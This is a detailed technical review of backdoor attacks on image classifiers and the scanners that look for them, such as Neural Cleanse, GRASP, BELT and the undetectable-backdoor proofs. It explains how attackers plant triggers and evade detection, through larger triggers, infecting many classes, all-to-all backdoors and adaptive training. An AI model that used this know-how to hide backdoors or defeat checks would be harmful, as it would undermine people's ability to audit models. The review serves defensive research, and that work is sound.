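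Pixel also detected WaNet backdoors, although it cannot represent a warp either. Its anomaly index was between 2.25 and 3.15 on four published WaNet models, while Neural Cleanse's stayed below 2 on all of them. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned to react to simple traces of the warp, such as curly lines. Neural Cleanse may therefore miss some WaNet models because of its optimiser rather than its blending equation, though four models are too few to say how many.

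### Why the search usually succeeds

Trigger inversion works as well as it does, even though local optima are common, because the optimiser does not have to find the planted trigger exactly. A model that has learned to react to a white square usually also reacts to a greyer square or to one with a corner missing. These approximate versions form a region around the planted trigger, and a search that enters the region at any point can follow the slope of the loss down.

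Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *Gradient Shaping* (2024), measure the size of this region by the trigger effective radius. For one image carrying the trigger, this is the smallest disturbance of the trigger area that makes the model stop choosing the target class. The radius for the whole model is the average over many images. They relate it to the change rate, which is how quickly the model's output changes as the input moves away from one with the trigger. Its formal version is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest value of

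‖f(x₂) − f(x₁)‖ / ‖x₂ − x₁‖

for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ close to the triggered one.

An invented one-dimensional example shows why the change rate matters. In one model, the probability of the target class is 1 at the planted trigger and falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 4, a change rate of 0.25. In another model, it falls to 0 at a distance of 0.5, a change rate of 2. Both backdoors work perfectly when the attacker uses the exact trigger. An optimiser that starts at a distance of 3 can follow the slope towards the trigger in the gradual model, but in the steep model the surface there is flat, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move. Even an optimiser that comes close may step over the trigger, because the sloped region is only one unit wide.

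Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss function with one dimension, made of straight pieces, in which the optimiser can no longer leave the region around the trigger once it has entered. Let q be the probability of starting outside the region and p the probability of entering it at any given step. The search then reaches the trigger within n steps with probability

1 − q · (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula follows from the paper's set-up but differs from the paper's own formula, which gives negative probabilities when n is large. With q = 0.9, p = 0.05 and 50 steps, the probability is 93%. If the region is ten times narrower, so that q = 0.99 and p = 0.005, it is 23%. Ten independent random starts would bring it back to about 93% but take ten times as much computing time. Real triggers have thousands of dimensions, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how many starts an actual scan would need.

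Zhu and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten backdoored ones for each of ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse detected attacks with a larger radius more easily, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in its ROC-AUC. But the attacks also differed in other ways. For example, Neural Cleanse has trouble with one of them, WaNet, for reasons unrelated to the radius. A better test is to keep the trigger the same and change only how the model responds to slightly altered versions of it.

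### Narrowing the region on purpose

Zhu and colleagues built the GRASP attack for this purpose. It makes the model's response fall off steeply around the planted trigger. The paper's abstract says that GRASP reduces the change rate, but the rest of the paper shows that GRASP increases it. GRASP can strengthen many existing attacks, including BadNets, and requires control over only part of the training data. The table shows the ROC-AUC of four scanners on CIFAR-10 models. TABOR is built on Neural Cleanse, and LSBA is another attack with patch triggers.

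| Scanner | BadNets | BadNets with GRASP | LSBA | LSBA with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| TABOR | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| K-Arm | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Pixel | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR were not much better than guessing after GRASP had changed the models. Pixel held up best. It still detected most of the BadNets backdoors but did much worse on LSBA. The BadNets result suggests that a smoother loss surface helps against deliberate obstruction as well as accidental local optima.

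The paper describes two clean and two backdoored models for each combination of attack, network type and image collection. With four models, ROC-AUC can take only a few values, and 0.80 is not one of them, so it is unclear what each number is based on. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the drop is consistent across four network types and three image collections.

Zhu and colleagues also took the candidates that Neural Cleanse had found in backdoored CIFAR-10 models and tried them on a clean model. Candidates from ordinary BadNets models worked on 0.05% of images, so they depended on the backdoor. Those from the GRASP models worked on 88.8%, so Neural Cleanse had evidently found natural triggers in these models and missed the planted one. Such candidates are also useless for repair. Retraining with them left the planted trigger with a success rate of 87.2%, compared with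 11.1% for ordinary BadNets.

Zhu and colleagues tried three optimisers with step sizes down to a tenth of the usual minimum, but the ROC-AUC of Neural Cleanse stayed at around 0.55. By their own argument, small steps keep the search from jumping over the trigger but do not help it find the region around it, which would take more starting points.

The backdoor remained about as reliable as before. After a slight change in brightness, the trigger worked on 90.0% of images with GRASP and 91.2% without it. After a slight loss of contrast, it worked on 76.6% with GRASP and 70.0% without it. The trigger usually still works after these changes, so it cannot be sensitive in every direction. GRASP therefore probably narrows the region much more in some directions than in others.

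The attacker also can't make the backdoor too sensitive to noise. If it is more sensitive than the model's ordinary task, the defender can add a little noise to every input and disable the trigger without changing other predictions. Zhu and colleagues therefore kept the radius large enough to prevent this.

### Counting the approximate triggers

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, start from the same observation. They call an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor a fuzzy trigger, and define the exclusivity of a backdoor as

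1 − (d / D)^(r · √N)

Here d is the largest disturbance a trigger can undergo and still work, and D is the largest disturbance that valid pixel values allow. N is the number of values in the trigger, and r is the range of each value. An exclusivity of 0 means the backdoor still works under even the most extreme disturbance found, while an exclusivity near 1 means only the exact trigger works.

The attack, also called BELT, raised the exclusivity of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 85% when the attacker controlled only the data, and to 87% when the attacker controlled the whole training process. These scores are based on the largest disturbance that still worked, which changed much less, falling from 7.76 to 6.68 and 6.36 respectively. The planted trigger was a square of 6 by 6 pixels with three colour channels, so N is 108 and its square root is about 10.4. The ratio 6.36 / 7.76 is 0.82, and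 0.82 to the power of 10.4 is about 0.13, which gives an exclusivity of 87%. Most of the apparent change therefore comes from the exponent.

The exponent is plausible, because in 108 dimensions a small reduction in radius removes almost all of a region's volume. If the fuzzy triggers filled a ball, shrinking its radius by 18% would leave less than a billionth of the volume. But d describes only the most distant fuzzy trigger that the measurement found, not how many of the closer ones still work, and the closer ones affect an optimiser's search just as much.

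BELT kept the attack success rate at 99.98% or above on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean images within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's. Neural Cleanse gave every BELT version of BadNets an average anomaly index below 2. ABS, which flags a model if a candidate trigger works on more than 88% of images, detected the ordinary BadNets models but missed the BELT versions. MOTH, which repairs models using inverted triggers, reduced the success rate of ordinary BadNets to 32% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 99% or more with BELT.

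The exclusivity score does not predict these results well. For ISSBA, whose faint noise differs from image to image, BELT raised exclusivity only from 22% to between 24% and 27%. MOTH cut the attack's success rate to 1% without BELT, but left it at 88% or more with BELT. Such a small change in exclusivity can hardly account for that difference. BELT must also affect something that the score does not capture, although Qiu and colleagues say that the score reflects stealth well.

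Defences that do not reconstruct triggers had mixed results. MNTD, which judges a model by its outputs, dropped from a ROC-AUC of 0.96 to between 0.76 and 0.78, which is still better than chance. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, reduced the attack's success only after removing 90% of the neurons, which left the model unusable. STRIP and SentiNet, which look for triggers in incoming images, also failed. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the model's accuracy more than it weakened the backdoor. At the strongest noise level tested, accuracy fell from 95% to 70%, while the trigger still worked on 91% of images.

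Qiu and colleagues identify one remaining way to detect the backdoor. If the attacker controls only the data, the poisoned images may still produce unusual activations, which a defender with the training data could look for. An attacker who controls the training can make the activations look more ordinary.

It is less clear which other defences work against GRASP. Zhu and colleagues paired each of the other defences with an attack already known to evade it, then added GRASP. On CIFAR-10, five methods that examine the weights or activations had ROC-AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 without GRASP and 0.57 to 0.66 with it. GRASP therefore does not make stealthy attacks easier to catch, but we can't tell from these results whether the same methods would catch plain BadNets with GRASP, the backdoor a defender would most like to know about after a failed inversion. Neither paper tested FeatureRE, UNICORN or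 BAN. BAN might be a good candidate because it disturbs the weights instead of searching for the trigger, so a steep surface around the trigger may not affect it much.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

GRASP and BELT make the search harder, but a better optimiser or more starting points might still find the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors no such improvement can help, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

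Their definition compares a yes-or-no classifier from an honest trainer, who runs the agreed training algorithm, with one from a dishonest trainer, who also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any input to flip the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two trainers' classifiers apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

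Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which differ in what the defender can see. One applies to any classifier but assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and observe the answers. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and overrides its normal answer if it finds one. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor without the key requires forging a signature. This is infeasible if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

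Someone who can inspect the network might notice the signature checker, since it is not hidden. But even with full access, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, which is what trigger inversion would have to do. The signature also depends on the rest of the input, so it is not a fixed patch.

The other result is more relevant to an ordinary white square, because here the trigger is the same small change for every input. The defender may see all the weights and the training data. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features:

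h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the weights gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training only sets the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but secretly makes every gᵢ · k close to a whole number plus one half, where k is the key. Adding k to the input shifts the argument of each cosine by 2π(gᵢ · k), so every cosine changes sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

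To detect the backdoor, a scanner would have to distinguish these weights from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers assumes that this lattice problem cannot be solved efficiently. A scanner that could efficiently find an unusually small trigger in the backdoored networks but not in the clean ones would tell the two kinds apart, and so solve the lattice problem. If the assumption holds, no such scanner exists, whatever optimiser it uses.

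A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It assumes that no efficient algorithm solves planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in an otherwise random network of connections. Nobody has proved either assumption, but no efficient algorithm is known for either problem.

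For a defender with full access, Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result only for two kinds of shallow network in which the first layer keeps its random weights. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions is broader than this result. An ordinary image classifier has many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether the hidden regularity would survive further training by gradient descent.

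One suggested defense does not require detecting the backdoor. The defender classifies several copies of each input, each with different random noise, and averages the answers, so that a small change to the input can no longer flip the result. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

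The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that the backdoors attackers plant are undetectable. BadNets, GRASP and BELT all poison the training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted this way probably don't meet their definition of undetectable. Competition results also show that a search can find many backdoors. By Zhu and colleagues' count, trigger inversion won nine of eleven TrojAI rounds.

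## Comparing trigger sizes, and how an attacker evens them out

Once the search finds the planted trigger, or a smaller pattern with the same effect, the scan uses the anomaly index to test whether that trigger is suspicious. The index measures how far a class's trigger size lies from the median of all classes, relative to the usual spread. Even when the search has found an ordinary backdoor, the index can stay low because the other classes are a poor basis for comparison or because an attacker has made the sizes more alike.

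### When the comparison fails without an attacker's help

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, prove that a model with two classes always has an anomaly index of 0.67. Call the two trigger sizes a and b, with a the smaller. The median lies halfway between them, so both classes are at the same distance from it, (b − a) / 2. The median of two equal distances is that same distance, which gives

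index = ((b − a) / 2) ÷ (1.4826 × (b − a) / 2) = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

For a yes-or-no classifier, the two trigger sizes cancel out of the index, which is 0.67 for sizes of 85 and 90 and also for sizes of 16 and 900. The scan therefore always finds such a classifier clean, even with a better optimiser or more images.

With three classes the index can vary, but it depends heavily on chance. The middle class is the median, so its distance is zero, and the median absolute deviation is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes. The smallest class therefore scores above 2 only if it is more than about three times as far from the middle class as the largest class is. In an invented example, a backdoored model has trigger sizes of 16, 80 and 84. The gaps are 64 and 4, and the index is 64 / (1.4826 × 4) = 10.8. If the largest size is 150 instead of 84, the gaps are 64 and 70, and the index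 drops to 0.67, although the target class's size is still 16.

False alarms are also common with three classes. A clean model with trigger sizes of 60, 80 and 84 would score 3.4. If the sizes in clean models were normally distributed, the scan would flag nearly a quarter of clean three-class models.

A fixed threshold like K-Arm's avoids the problem and works for any number of classes, including two, but the defender needs a threshold that suits the kind of model.

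Having many classes does not guarantee a useful comparison either. A trigger's size cannot be negative, so it can be below the median by at most the median itself. If the median absolute deviation is more than about 34% of the median, even a trigger of size zero scores below 2, so the scan cannot flag any trigger. The deviation was only 15% of the median (12.5 out of 82) in the ten-class example from the beginning, but it could exceed 34% in a model whose ordinary classes differ more in trigger size.

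Qiu and colleagues (2022) also found that Neural Cleanse can fail on models with many classes. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four large network types and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The triggers, a plain white square and triangle, each covered 3.5% of the image and worked more than 99% of the time, so Neural Cleanse should have found them easily.

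It distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of the eight pairs, the CIFAR-10 pair with the shallowest network. In two of the traffic-sign pairs, both models scored above 2, and in the other five pairs, both scored below. It therefore detected three of the eight backdoors and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks compute more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. If so, the failure begins in the search for the trigger, before the sizes are compared. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse detected almost all the patch backdoors in the tests that accompanied BAN, which included a network with 121 layers. Some of the failures may also be due to chance, since each combination was tested with only one pair of models.

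### Making the target's trigger larger

An attacker who wants the target class to blend in can plant a larger trigger, but the candidate may still be much smaller than the planted one. In the two Trojan Attack face recognisers, the planted triggers covered about 3,500 pixels, while the candidates had sizes of 311 and 574. For plain white squares, the candidate grew along with the planted trigger.

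In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues tested larger triggers on their traffic-sign model by increasing the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor until the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. Above that size, the candidate trigger for the target class was about as large as those for the other classes. The largest triggers it could detect covered 18% of the image for the digit recogniser and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 classes.

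Wang and colleagues explain these limits by the size of the ordinary candidates. When a model has more classes, moving every image into one of them takes a larger change, so a planted trigger can be larger and still stand out. The face recogniser fits this explanation, but the number of classes is evidently only a rough guide, since the traffic-sign model has four times as many classes as the digit recogniser and almost the same limit.

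The drawback of a large trigger for the attacker is that people may notice it. Anyone who looks at a traffic sign will notice a white square that covers a fifth of it, though nobody may be looking if the system is automated. A large trigger can also be inconspicuous, like the faint overlay of the Blend attack.

Making a trigger fainter may instead make the attack less reliable. *TrojanZoo* (2020), which compared eight attacks and twelve defences, reports that most attacks succeeded much less often once the trigger was more than 60% transparent. The BadNets trigger worked on 72% of CIFAR-10 images when it was 80% transparent, compared with 93% when it was opaque. However, these triggers were squares of 3 by 3 pixels, and a faint pattern spread over the whole image gives the network many more altered pixels to respond to.

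An attacker can also accept a lower success rate. If the planted trigger works on only 93% of images, it falls short of the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, so the search has to add pixels until most of the images on which the backdoor fails also change class.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, tried both approaches. Their attacker does not poison any training data but changes the weights of a finished network directly. They gave digit recognisers a checkerboard trigger and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each model, with its original settings:

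| Trigger | Success rate of the trigger | Share of scans that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than 12 × 12 pixels | over 98% | at most 10% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 93% | 0% |

The models classified at least 94% of clean digits correctly, compared with 97% for the unaltered network. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the difference, but few would take it as a sign of tampering.

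The result in the first row probably has little to do with how the attacker inserted the backdoor. A 12-by-12-pixel square covers 18% of a digit image, the same limit Wang and colleagues found for models with poisoned training data. Hong and colleagues say that slight changes to the attack, such as a larger trigger or a lower success rate, are enough to avoid detection. The result in the second row is more worrying because the trigger covers only 8% of the image, well within the range Neural Cleanse can normally detect.

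A defender could respond by lowering the success rate that the search requires. If the search requires 90% instead of 99%, a trigger that works on 93% of images is enough by itself, and the candidate does not have to grow. This should do little harm elsewhere, since detection depends little on the exact level, but Hong and colleagues did not test it. The attacker could then lower the trigger's success rate further, but each reduction makes the backdoor less useful. A 7% failure rate matters little if the attacker can try again, but it is a serious drawback when there is only one chance to get past a face recogniser at a border.

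Hong and colleagues doubt that scanners can stop attackers from hiding backdoors. They compare a neural network to a compiled program, in which no automatic tool can find every function that a programmer has hidden. They suggest that whoever trains the model should supply a cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, though they acknowledge that nobody can yet do this efficiently.

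### Making the other triggers smaller

An attacker can plant additional backdoors with small triggers in other classes instead of enlarging the target class's trigger. The target class's trigger is then no longer the only small one.

The ten-class example shows how this affects the index. Its sizes were 16, 62, 70, 75, 80, 84, 88, 95, 101 and 110, and the class at 16 was the target. Suppose the attacker infects more classes, each time replacing the smallest ordinary size with a small one:

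| Infected classes | Their trigger sizes | Median of all ten sizes | Median absolute deviation | Index of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 82 | 12.5 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 15, 16 | 82 | 12.5 | 3.62 |
| 3 | 14, 15, 16 | 82 | 16 | 2.87 |
| 4 | 14, 15, 16, 17 | 82 | 23.5 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 51 | 36.5 | 0.68 |

With three infected classes, all three still score above 2 and the scan flags them, but with four, none does. The median size is 82 in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the spread. With four infected classes, the ten distances from the median are 2, 2, 6, 13, 19, 28, 65, 66, 67 and 68. Their median is 23.5, so the smallest class scores 68 / (1.4826 × 23.5) = 1.95. Each additional backdoor adds another large distance, which raises the median distance, so the scan treats large differences between classes as normal for this model.

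With five infected classes, the median trigger size falls between the infected and ordinary groups, and the index is almost the same as for a model with two classes. With six, the median falls within the infected group. The four ordinary classes then become outliers, with indices of up to 15, but the scan ignores them because their triggers are larger than the median.

The limit depends on the triggers' size as well as their number. If the four infected classes had triggers of size 10, they would score 2.07, and the scan would still flag them.

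Wang and colleagues measured how many infected classes Neural Cleanse could handle in real models:

| Model | Classes | Most infected classes it could detect | Share of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 19% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 37% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

The digit recogniser has the same limit as the invented example, which is partly a coincidence. The traffic-sign model has the lowest limit as a share of its classes, probably because its ordinary trigger sizes vary more relative to their median, so the infected classes stood out less to begin with.

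Planting more backdoors makes an attacker less likely to be caught by this test, although Wang and colleagues expected attackers to plant few to stay hidden.

In three of the four models (digit, traffic-sign and PubFig), Wang and colleagues could give every class its own trigger without reducing accuracy on clean images. The YouTube model had less spare capacity, and its triggers worked less often, on average, once more than 15.6% of its classes (about 200) were infected. To escape the outlier test in that model, an attacker would have to infect more than 375 classes and accept less reliable triggers.

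The defender can still find the backdoors, because only the comparison has failed. When the outlier test missed the backdoors in the traffic-sign model, the search had still reconstructed the correct trigger for every infected class. These candidates were all smaller than those for the uninfected classes and looked similar to the planted triggers. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a cautious defender look at every candidate instead of relying on the index. In the example, sizes of 14, 15, 16 and 17 followed by 80 would make anyone suspicious. A program could also look for such a gap, but clean models may have gaps too, so someone would have to find out how wide a gap is normal.

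A person can inspect 43 patterns in a few minutes, but inspecting 1,283 is tedious. Inspection also helps only if the trigger is recognisably artificial. A neat square in one corner is, but scattered coloured pixels could just as well be a natural weakness of the model.

As a precaution, the defender can also retrain the model to ignore the candidate triggers for every class, without first deciding which classes are suspicious. Wang and colleagues, who call this kind of repair unlearning, tested it on a traffic-sign model in which all 43 classes were infected. Repairing every class reduced the triggers' average success rate to 2.83%.

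When several triggers led to one class, the repeated repair used against the nine white squares in the traffic-sign model also worked on the other three models, lowering the success rate of every trigger in them to below 5%.

Repair also has drawbacks. In most of these experiments, Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the original training data, which a buyer of a finished model may not have. Repairing a single backdoor in the traffic-sign model lowered its accuracy on clean images by 3.6 percentage points, though the loss was smaller or absent in the other models. Pang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *TROJANZOO*, an early version of the TrojanZoo paper, that unlearning can introduce new vulnerabilities while removing the existing backdoor.

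### Backdoors that use every class

At its limit, this approach produces a universal backdoor, in which every class has its own trigger and the attacker can choose any target at the time of the attack. The models in which Wang and colleagues infected every class are small examples. If the ten sizes in the example are instead the whole numbers from 14 to 23, the median is 18.5 and the median absolute deviation is 2.5. The smallest class then scores 1.21, and no class stands out because there are no clean classes to compare with.

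A fixed threshold works much better here. If clean models of the same kind have trigger sizes of around 80, a model with ten sizes of around 18 is very suspicious. The attacker could respond with larger triggers, but would have to enlarge all of them, which would make them all more visible.

An all-to-all backdoor has a single trigger whose effect depends on the original class. In a traffic-sign model, it might turn each kind of sign into the next one on the list. Every class is again a target, but the planted trigger moves only one kind of sign into each, so the candidates for all 43 classes are of ordinary size, as with a source-specific backdoor. A fixed threshold does not help, and neither does inspecting the candidates, because none of them resembles the planted trigger.

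Xu and colleagues, who developed BAN, say that methods that run one search per class are weak against all-to-all attacks. BAN avoids those searches, but it relies on the model's mistakes concentrating in one class, and there is no reason to expect that from an all-to-all backdoor. FeatureRE, which does not compare classes, found most of the all-to-all backdoors in its own tests.

Comparing pairs of classes should also work. An all-to-all backdoor in a model with 43 classes creates 43 shortcuts among 1,806 ordered pairs, or 2.4%. That is far below the shares at which the outlier test broke down, so the infected pairs should stand out. However, the scan needs 42 times as many searches, and the advantage disappears in models with few classes. For example, three of the six pairs are infected in a model with three classes.

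The attacker gives up some control in return. A trigger that makes the model label each sign as the next one on the list cannot make it label a stop sign as whatever the attacker wants. Such a trigger may be enough for someone who only wants the system to make mistakes, but not for someone who wants a face recogniser to identify them as a particular employee.

### Training the model to pass the scan

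The attacks described so far change the trigger or the number of infected classes. An attacker who controls training can also use an adaptive attack, which trains the model to pass a particular detector as well. GRASP and BELT come close to adaptive attacks because they make the planted trigger hard for any search to find.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) study an attacker who tampers with the code a company uses to train its model. In one experiment, they trained a network on ImageNet to classify any image containing a small pixel pattern as a hen. They trained one version without trying to evade detection and another to keep Neural Cleanse from finding an unusually small mask for the hen class. They then ran Neural Cleanse on both versions and a clean model.

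Trigger inversion clearly found the small trigger in the ordinary backdoored model. In the model trained to pass, the mask was even larger than in the clean model. The planted pattern still worked on 99.94% of images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9%, to 68.2%, which a company without a clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

The experiment compares mask sizes between three models and doesn't give an anomaly index, so it doesn't directly show whether the scan would have detected the backdoor. But a class whose mask is larger than in a clean model is unlikely to stand out as small. A fixed threshold wouldn't help, since the mask is as large as one from an uninfected class. Inspecting every candidate wouldn't help either, because the search no longer finds the planted trigger, though it still found all of them in the models with many infected classes. For the same reason,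 unlearning would train the model to ignore the wrong pattern.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the training instead of the model. Training a model for additional goals requires additional computation, so a company can compare the sequence of operations in each training step with a published version that an expert has approved. The check assumes that the attacker can change only the code that computes the loss. It doesn't help a buyer who receives a finished model.

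A model can also evade Neural Cleanse even if the attack wasn't designed specifically to do so. *TrojanZoo* includes an attack called IMC (input-model co-optimisation), which adjusts the trigger and the model together. The table shows average results for ten models per attack. The first two columns of figures are anomaly indices for the target class. The last column is for STRIP, which mixes each incoming image with clean images and flags it if the model's answer stays unusually certain. It shows the share of trigger-carrying images that STRIP caught when it also flagged 5% of clean images.

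| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.02 | 7% |
| Trojan Attack | 2.69 | 4.16 | 13% |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 2.88 | 91% |
| Module added to the network | 0.04 | – | 10% |
| IMC | 1.66 | 3.15 | 99% |

Neural Cleanse's average anomaly index for IMC is too low to flag the attack, although ABS and STRIP both detect it. *TrojanZoo* attributes the low index to IMC keeping its changes to the model small. In one test, IMC's trigger worked on every image, while the model's accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on whether the attacker trained the model from scratch or altered a clean one.

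The attack in the fourth row leaves the original network unchanged and attaches a small module that recognises the trigger and overrides the network's answer. Neural Cleanse finds almost nothing in this case. But Pang and colleagues point out that a changed structure is easier to discover by checking the network against its specification, which requires no search for a trigger.

The results in the table are a good reason to use several detectors, since Neural Cleanse catches BadNets, which STRIP barely detects, and STRIP almost always catches IMC, which Neural Cleanse misses. But using more detectors also produces more false alarms. If two detectors each flag 5% of clean models and make their mistakes independently, 9.75% of clean models are flagged by at least one. STRIP also cannot check a model before it is in use, because it needs an image that contains the trigger.

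The attacker can also adapt to other detectors. *TrojanZoo* adapted IMC to four defences, including ABS and STRIP but not Neural Cleanse, and the adapted attack did considerably better against all four. With a trigger of 6 by 6 pixels, the share of triggered images that STRIP caught fell by more than 85 percentage points. Larger triggers made the adaptation more effective because they gave the attacker more pixels to adjust. This is a disadvantage for an attacker who also has to get past Neural Cleanse, where a few extra pixels may be harmless but a large trigger has to be very large before it blends in.

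It is less clear whether one model can evade several detectors at once. *TrojanZoo* adapted the attack to one defence at a time, and so did Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. In their tests, evading Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy by 0.9%, and evading SentiNet, a detector that looks at which part of an image the model relies on, lowered it by 0.3%. A model that has to evade both might lose more accuracy, or its trigger might work less often. The early version of the *TrojanZoo* paper states that combining complementary defences makes them significantly more robust, whereas the later version lists such combinations as future research.

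## Checking a candidate trigger when the true one is unknown

When a scan flags a class, the defender has a small candidate trigger but doesn't know whether it works on new images, whether it matches a planted trigger, or whether anyone planted one. The search can only establish that the candidate works. It minimizes ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|, which is low when the model assigns the altered images to the target class and the mask is small, regardless of why the model reacts to the pattern. A working candidate can therefore look nothing like the planted trigger, and it can also turn up in a model that nobody has tampered with.

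### Whether the candidate works

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, use the term "functional recovery" for finding any trigger that works, whether or not it is the planted one. A candidate z changes an input X into T_z(X). It counts as a success if

Pr[f(T_z(X)) = t] ≥ τ

where X is a random input from outside the target class t, and τ is a chosen success rate such as 90%.

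The defender can estimate this probability from images held out from the search. The search images would give too favourable a figure because the optimiser may have fitted the pattern to them. With r independent held-out images, the probability that the measured rate is off by η or more is at most 2 · e^(−2rη²). This is a standard inequality, which Hwang and Seok also use. It implies that 738 images are enough to be 95% sure that the error is below five percentage points. About 1,490 are enough to be equally sure about all 43 candidates of a traffic-sign model at once.

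The inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every possible success rate. If the threshold is 90% and the true rate is either below 85% or above 95%, the usual normal approximation requires only about 140 images. But a defender with ten images for each of ten classes has just 100, and the search has probably already used them.

Passing this test is weak evidence of a backdoor because, as Jindal and colleagues found, Neural Cleanse's candidates pass it in clean models too.

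Hwang and Seok ask how many predictions a defender needs to find a working trigger when the defender can only submit images and read the predicted class. They built two families of backdoored models, FAST and SLOW, in which each model reacts to exactly one pattern from a public list. The two families have the same success rates, and across each family a given query returns each class equally often. They differ only in which models return which wrong class.

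For families of 48 models, the best possible strategy needs at most 5 queries for FAST and 15 for SLOW. In FAST, the wrong answers work like binary digits, so five of them can distinguish 2⁵ = 32 models, and the same five queries also suffice for the other 16. SLOW contains a group of 16 models from which, in the worst case, a query removes only one. If the defender learns only whether the answer was the target class, each family needs 47 queries. Allowing two working patterns per model instead of one reduces these counts from 5, 15 and 47 to 4, 8 and 23.

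Hwang and Seok also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that gave the prescribed answers without error. The working patterns succeeded on more than 99.9% of test images, so a trigger's reliability is a poor predictor of how many queries it takes to find.

The set-up is artificial because the defender knows the target class, the list of patterns and every model in the family. In an ordinary backdoored model, a wrong pattern usually leaves the image in its correct class, which is closer to the 47-query case. Real backdoors also respond to approximate versions of their triggers, which makes the search easier. The numbers don't apply to a scanner with access to the weights, because gradients provide much more information than a predicted class does.

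### Whether it matches the planted trigger

Researchers can check for a match because they planted the trigger themselves. Wang and colleagues compared the candidates with the planted triggers in their six infected models. They also looked at the second-to-last layer of each network and picked out the 1% of neurons that reacted most to the backdoor. These neurons were enough to make the attack work even with all the others in the layer set to zero. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the rise in these neurons' average activation under the planted trigger the candidate reproduced:

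| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of candidate | Share of the rise in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 87% |
| Faces (YouTube) | 25 | 23 | 84% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | 68% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311 | 40% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 45% |

In the first four models, which have ordinary BadNets backdoors, the candidate appeared in the same place as the planted white square and looked roughly like it. Some pixels were missing, and in the models with colour images, many of the remaining ones were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, and that the penalty on size removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

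In the two Trojan Attack models, the candidates looked different from the planted triggers and appeared elsewhere in the image. Trojan Square's candidate was 11 times smaller than the planted square. The candidate still activated the same neurons, but less than half as strongly as the planted trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack, which ties the trigger to chosen neurons, unavoidably affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor.

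The activation evidence is weaker than it looks because two unrelated triggers for the same class would share some activations. The second-to-last layer feeds directly into the final decision, so any pattern that forces the network to output the target class has to excite neurons in that layer that favour the class. Genuine pictures of the target class should excite these neurons too, so they would make a useful comparison.

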